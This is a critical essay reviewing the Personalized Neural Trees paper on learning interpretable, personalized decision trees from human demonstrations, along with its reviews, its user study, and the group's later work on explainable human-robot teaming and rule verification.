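The 2019 preprint did include a test on observed human decisions, taken from recorded games of StarCraft II, with the hundreds of possible actions grouped into 40. The soft tree with ω had an average loss of 0.0960 and its discretized version 0.0985 (lower is better), so discretizing the tree raised the loss only slightly. The NeurIPS paper omits this test.

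### Robot table tennis

The fourth test does use recorded human behaviour. Ten people guided a robot arm by hand through four table-tennis strokes (push, topspin, slice and lob), which gave 40 recordings. Paleja and colleagues split the movement of the arm's tip into three main axes and labelled each moment by the axis with the most movement. The model chose among six labels, presumably one for each direction along each axis.

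The PNT predicted 59.60% of the labels correctly, well ahead of InfoGAIL (36.70%) and the method of Nikolaidis and colleagues (31.20%). Random guessing would get about 17%. The supplement reports no margins of error and no score for a discretized tree, and 40 recordings is very little data. It also isn't clear that ω captured anything about the individual player, because a lob differs from a slice no matter who plays it.

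Paleja et al. first turned the continuous movement into a choice among six labels, and nobody checked whether a robot following the predictions would hit the ball. The test therefore gives less support than the paper suggests for the claim that the PNT extends naturally to continuous problems such as controlling a robot's joints.

### What produced the lead

Reviewer 2 suspected that the tests suited trees and asked how ordinary trees performed. The authors pointed to the row for the ordinary tree given ω and added results for one without it, which were 55.76%, 32.4% and 74.9% in the three main tests. The reviewer accepted this and raised the paper's score. For Reviewer 3, they added results for the soft tree without ω. These results show that a tree alone isn't enough. In the scheduling test, the soft tree beat InfoGAIL by 27 points without personalization, and adding ω raised its result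 by another 44 points.

These results don't show that a tree is necessary. Testing that requires a neural network that also uses ω and pairwise comparisons, which the 2019 preprint includes. The network scored 99.80% on simulated scheduling, against 100% for the soft tree with ω, and 95.65% against 94.79% on the two-strategy problem. It also had the lower loss on StarCraft II (0.0866). The tree structure therefore seems to have contributed little to accuracy beyond ω and pairwise comparisons, so the reason to use a tree is that people can read it.

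The pairwise comparisons, however, probably contributed a lot. *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2019) used a similar problem with 20 tasks, two agents and three scheduling rules. Switching to comparisons made its personalized neural network roughly four times as good at predicting the next task. In the 2020 scheduling test, the PNT used comparisons, but according to the supplement, the "Sammut et al.", "Nikolaidis et al." and InfoGAIL networks chose directly among the 20 tasks. Part of the PNT's lead over these networks therefore comes from an idea from 2016 that they could have used too.

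Even the 2016 method seems to have been tested in a weakened form. According to the supplement, its comparisons used only a 0-or-1 code for each task, "as done in the original paper". But the original method subtracted the tasks' actual features, such as deadlines and distances, and the scheduling rule depends on those features. The PNT's comparisons did use task features. The paper doesn't include the 2016 tree with its proper comparisons and ω added, which would have been the most informative baseline.

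InfoGAIL had a different disadvantage, since it ran without its simulator. That is a fair test for a workplace that has no simulator, but the scheduling problem was itself a simulation, and the PNT acted in it for the DAgger test. The full InfoGAIL could have run there too. The 25.72% score is for the reduced version only.

### Whether the schedules were any good

Reviewer 3 also asked about the quality of the schedules the models produce. The authors replied that they had only the schedulers' decision rules and no true measure of quality, and called the question an interesting one for future work.

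That answer is hard to reconcile with the DAgger test, which counted completed schedules. The tasks have deadlines and waiting times, so a program can check whether a schedule meets them and how long the schedule takes. In 2016, Gombolay and colleagues let their tree play the missile-defence game and compared its points with those of human players.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for such a check. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96.13% of the time would reproduce a whole 20-task schedule in only about 45% of cases. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, though one might be harmless because two tasks were equally good and another might cause a missed deadline ten steps later. And because accuracy measures only agreement with the demonstrator, a PNT that perfectly imitates someone who always takes the highest-numbered task scores 100%, however bad the resulting schedule.

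## Whether people can use the trees: the user study and later work

Paleja and colleagues tested whether people can read and use a discretized PNT by having twenty university students work out by hand which task the tree and a small neural network would each choose. The students rated the tree as more interpretable than the network (p < 0.05). They also answered faster and more accurately with the tree (both p < 0.01).

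### Working out a model's choice by hand

The students' problem had only three tasks, each with a utility from 1 to 3. Each simulated scheduler had a hidden preference for either the highest or the lowest utility. The researchers made the PNT and the network, which also received ω, as small as they could without losing accuracy. They then discretized the PNT and rounded the numbers in both models to the nearest 0.25. Rounding lowered accuracy by about 2% but kept the survey to a reasonable length.

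To use the tree, students had to answer a few yes-or-no tests and read the choice at the leaf they reached. To use the network, they had to multiply the inputs by their weights and add up the results for every unit in each layer, then find the largest output. They also answered a 13-item questionnaire about whether they understood the parts of each model and how it turned an input into a choice.

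The supplement makes the results harder to interpret. It reports 35 responses, compared with the paper's 20 students, but the groups it lists, of 14, 11 and 15, add up to 40. The researchers threw out nonsensical answers, such as letters in place of numbers, which could explain the paper's lower count but not why the groups add up to more than 35.

Each group worked with a different kind of model, and each student used both a tree and a network of that kind. Standard models chose directly among the three tasks, pointwise models scored one task at a time, and pairwise models compared two tasks at a time, as the PNT does for scheduling. The paper's main result compares the pairwise tree with the standard network, so the two sets of scores appear to come from different students. Yet the paper reports paired tests, which are meant for two scores from the same person. Pairing different students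 at random wouldn't create a false difference, but it's unclear how the researchers paired a group of 15 with a group of 14, and none of the reviewers mentioned the issue.

The supplement also has a cleaner comparison, in which students in the pairwise group used both the pairwise tree and the pairwise network. The tree did better on every measure. Students rated it as more interpretable (p < 0.01 for the model and p < 0.05 for the process), were faster with it (p = 0.001) and made fewer mistakes (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that a small tree is easier to work through than a small network of the same kind.

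Participants gave more correct answers with the tree than with the pointwise network (p < 0.05), but they were not significantly faster (p = 0.37). One likely reason they were not faster is that they had to work through the pairwise tree once for every pair of tasks. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three tasks to 190 with 20, so although each comparison may be easy to read, nobody would work out a full scheduling decision this way.

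### Whether the study asked the right question

Reviewer 3 had no complaint about how the researchers ran the study, but doubted that it tested their claims. The reviewer argued that in practice nobody would calculate the output of a neural network or a large tree by hand, and that a calculation with fewer steps is unsurprisingly easier. The reviewer suggested testing whether people could find and repair the flaw in a flawed model, or whether knowing the rules helps them notice a wrong decision. The reviewer also objected that the questionnaire left "interpretable" vaguely defined.

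The authors agreed that they hadn't defined "interpretable" but argued that this didn't bias the result, because each participant applied her own definition to both models. They also offered to reword two hypotheses. The reviewer accepted the argument but replied that the study could then show only how people like these students answer when asked whether a model is interpretable. Though the reviewer expected trees to be more interpretable in many situations, they still found the study unconvincing.

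The paper's argument holds for the comparison within the pairwise group, but not for the main result if the tree and network ratings came from different people.

The paper was accepted despite these objections, but the meta-reviewer asked the authors to make the changes they had promised, and they made some of them. The published paper describes the result on correct answers as "easier to simulate", which matches what the students did. It describes the result on time as "quicker to validate", though the students didn't check the models for faults. Reviewer 3 had also asked for a note that these measures may have limited practical use, but the published account of the study doesn't include one.

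Reviewer 4 pointed out that trees are easier to read than networks only while they are small, and that a very small network can be readable too. The authors replied that they had minimized the size of both models. The study therefore doesn't show whether people could follow a tree as large as the one for the taxi problem.

### Reading a teammate's tree during a game

Later experiments by the same group came closer to Reviewer 3's suggestions, because people were given a tree to help them with a task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), a person and a simulated robot worked together to build a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot could collect materials and craft parts, but only the person could build. The robot followed four-leaf decision trees that the researchers had written by hand, so the experiments tested whether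 a tree helps its reader, not whether an algorithm can learn a good one.

In one experiment, 48 people watched three sessions of about ten minutes each. They saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, or the full tree with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked questions. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the robot made decisions. The tree also helped them predict what the robot would do next (p < 0.05 compared with no explanation).

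A separate experiment tested whether this understanding made teams faster. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house three times, once with no explanation, once with the short phrase and once with the tree. The researchers classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree (both p < 0.05), and were no faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without (p < 0.05). They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own decision rules.

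Even so, participants rated the robot with the visible tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. People can rate a readable model highly even when reading it doesn't help them work, which is a reason to interpret the 2020 questionnaire cautiously.

The experiment is a harsh test of trees, though, because players had to read them while racing to finish a building. A resource nurse could study a scheduling rule before her shift. The groups were also small, and the researchers divided players into experts and novices only after seeing the building times.

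### Letting people edit the tree

Another possible advantage of a readable model is that people can change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and a program share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups.

They first showed why someone might want to change an AI teammate. In one kitchen, the sensible plan is to pass ingredients across a central counter. When a person tried this with a publicly available AI, it froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored 0. When the person switched to working separately, as the AI did, the team scored 40. The AI had learned with simulated partners and couldn't adapt to someone who worked differently from them.

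For the main experiment, the researchers trained tree-based teammates by trial and error, using hard yes-or-no tests from the start as in an ICCT. After the researchers removed redundant branches, one tree had two leaves and the other three. Fifty people took part, ten in each of five conditions:

- People could edit the tree after each round, building it up to as many as 16 leaves.
- The program retrained itself for five minutes after each round and then showed people its tree.
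- People could see the tree, which never changed.
- People played with the same unchanging tree but couldn't see it.
- People played with a neural network, which they couldn't see or change.

Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work alone but earned more by cooperating.

In the kitchen with the barrier, teams with the neural network had significantly higher best scores than teams in any of the four tree conditions. Some people who edited their trees beat the network's best score in later rounds, but no group improved significantly from the first round to the last.

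In the other kitchen, people who could edit the tree had higher best scores than people in the other three tree conditions (p < 0.05). They also improved over the four rounds, as did the group whose program retrained itself. Scores with the network were again higher than in the three tree conditions without editing, but their lead over the editing group's scores was not significant. In the final round, when the researchers had told people to score as high as possible, the editing group was significantly ahead only of the group that saw an unchanging tree.

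The most direct test of readability compared visible and hidden versions of the same tree, and seeing the tree did not improve scores. The benefit seems to have come from being able to change the teammate. That may require readability, since people can hardly edit rules they don't understand. But nobody in the experiment could correct the neural network, for instance by telling it what to do, so the experiment can't show that a tree is the best way to give people control.

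The network also started with a large advantage. With simulated partners, it averaged 403 points against the tree's 315 in the kitchen with the barrier, and 295 against 171 in the second kitchen. A simple hand-written cooperative strategy scored 408 there, well above any group's score with a learned teammate.

Participants who already knew decision trees also gained more from editing in the second kitchen (p < 0.01), and most participants were engineering students. The editing tool's usability ratings averaged 58, but some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. Paleja reports in his thesis that 49% of the words the editing group used for their teammate in the second kitchen were negative, compared with 19% of the words used for the neural network. One participant gave up on steering the AI and said, "I'll do what it wants me to do."

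*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a different way to make a tree-based teammate more cooperative. Its tree predicts what its partner will do, then chooses its own action. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, if a soup is ready and the tree predicts that the person will deliver it, the tree starts on the onions for the next soup. With human partners, the full method had higher average scores than two reduced versions in all five kitchens, though not every difference was significant. These scores are evidence that predicting a partner's behaviour helps a tree cooperate, but they don't measure whether people benefit from reading the tree.

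### Checking rules for faults

Paleja and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their trees would let people verify that a program meets safety constraints. That is harder than any task they gave the students, who had to work out a model's choice for one set of inputs at a time, because checking for safety requires considering every situation that could arise.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what a system must do and when. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of these rules would keep a game character safe and let it complete its task. On average, people got 45% of the answers right, although researchers often describe such rules as readable.

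After moving to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Paleja co-wrote a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which gave 55 people ten problems each. In each problem, they had to decide whether a set of rules guaranteed that a character would reach its goal within 30 steps without getting caught. Some participants only gave an answer. Others first had to draw example routes that obeyed the rules, and some of them were told whether their routes did.

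Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a person checking the rules is a weak safeguard against faulty ones. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three groups (62% without routes, 66% with routes, and 67% with routes and feedback).

These rules had 43 to 97 symbols each, which made them more complicated than the small trees of 2020, so the figures don't carry over directly to a discretized PNT. But according to Hurley and colleagues, accuracy in the 2023 experiment stayed below 50% even with aids that other researchers had proposed, including translation into decision trees. So presenting rules as a tree is not enough to make them easy to check. Hurley and colleagues compare calling a method interpretable without evidence to calling it accurate without reporting its accuracy, though the PNT paper did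 test its claim with people.

### What the researchers concede

In his thesis, Paleja accepts several of these limits. He writes that interpretability depends on the person and the task. He adds that trees may be the wrong way to communicate during live teamwork, because they take time to read and seeing several at once overloads people. He expects trees to be more useful to engineers who check and debug a model, but notes that nobody on his projects had tested this.

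Paleja also accepts that complex problems may need trees too large for people to work through. He suggests showing only the part of the tree that applies to a given set of situations, or having a program describe the tree in ordinary language. The first idea suits the PNT, since fixing one person's ω already removes branches. The second is riskier. Hurley and colleagues avoided translating their rules because earlier experiments had found that people reading logical rules in everyday language rely on intuition instead of following the logic.

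### Personalization after the PNT

In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Gombolay (2024) presents the PNT as part of a larger effort to make robots do what their users want. He distinguishes aligning a robot's behaviour, so that it acts as a person would want in a given situation, from aligning its values, so that it pursues the outcomes the person wants. By this distinction, the PNT aligns behaviour, since it learns which action a person would take rather than what the person is trying to achieve.

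Gombolay argues that people could debug a discretized PNT by editing it directly, or by replacing or adding to the demonstrations that caused its errors. The Overcooked experiment gives some support for direct editing, though its trees weren't learned from demonstrations. Neither that experiment nor the 2020 study tested whether people can find such demonstrations. Gombolay also cautions that it is hard to explain complex behaviour precisely with a small model, and that people sometimes prefer explanations that don't help them much.

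Much of the lab's other work on personalization involves learning rewards, which are numerical descriptions of what a person is trying to achieve. One method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (2020), splits the reward into a part shared by everyone doing the task and a part specific to each strategy. In table tennis, for example, the shared part might be returning the ball, and the strategy-specific part might be a preference for topspin. Like the PNT, it learns from everyone's data while keeping the differences between people.

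The 2020 version needed labels that identified each strategy. A later method called FLAIR (2023) doesn't need them and keeps learning as new people give demonstrations. Gombolay reports that when people taught a real robot table-tennis strokes, FLAIR matched their wishes better than separate models for each person, both by objective measures and in their own ratings. Another version, DROID (2023), learns from existing records without trial and error. The researchers used it to infer the preferences of the NASA planners who design routes for the Curiosity rover on Mars.

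A reward can be more useful than a copy of someone's decisions, because a program can use it to plan towards the same goal in situations the person never faced, and may find a better way to reach that goal. But Multi-Style Reward Distillation learns its rewards with neural networks, so it doesn't produce a readable tree, and the trees in the Overcooked experiment had no personal embeddings. So the lab has mostly pursued personalization and readability separately, as Reviewer 4 recommended in 2020.
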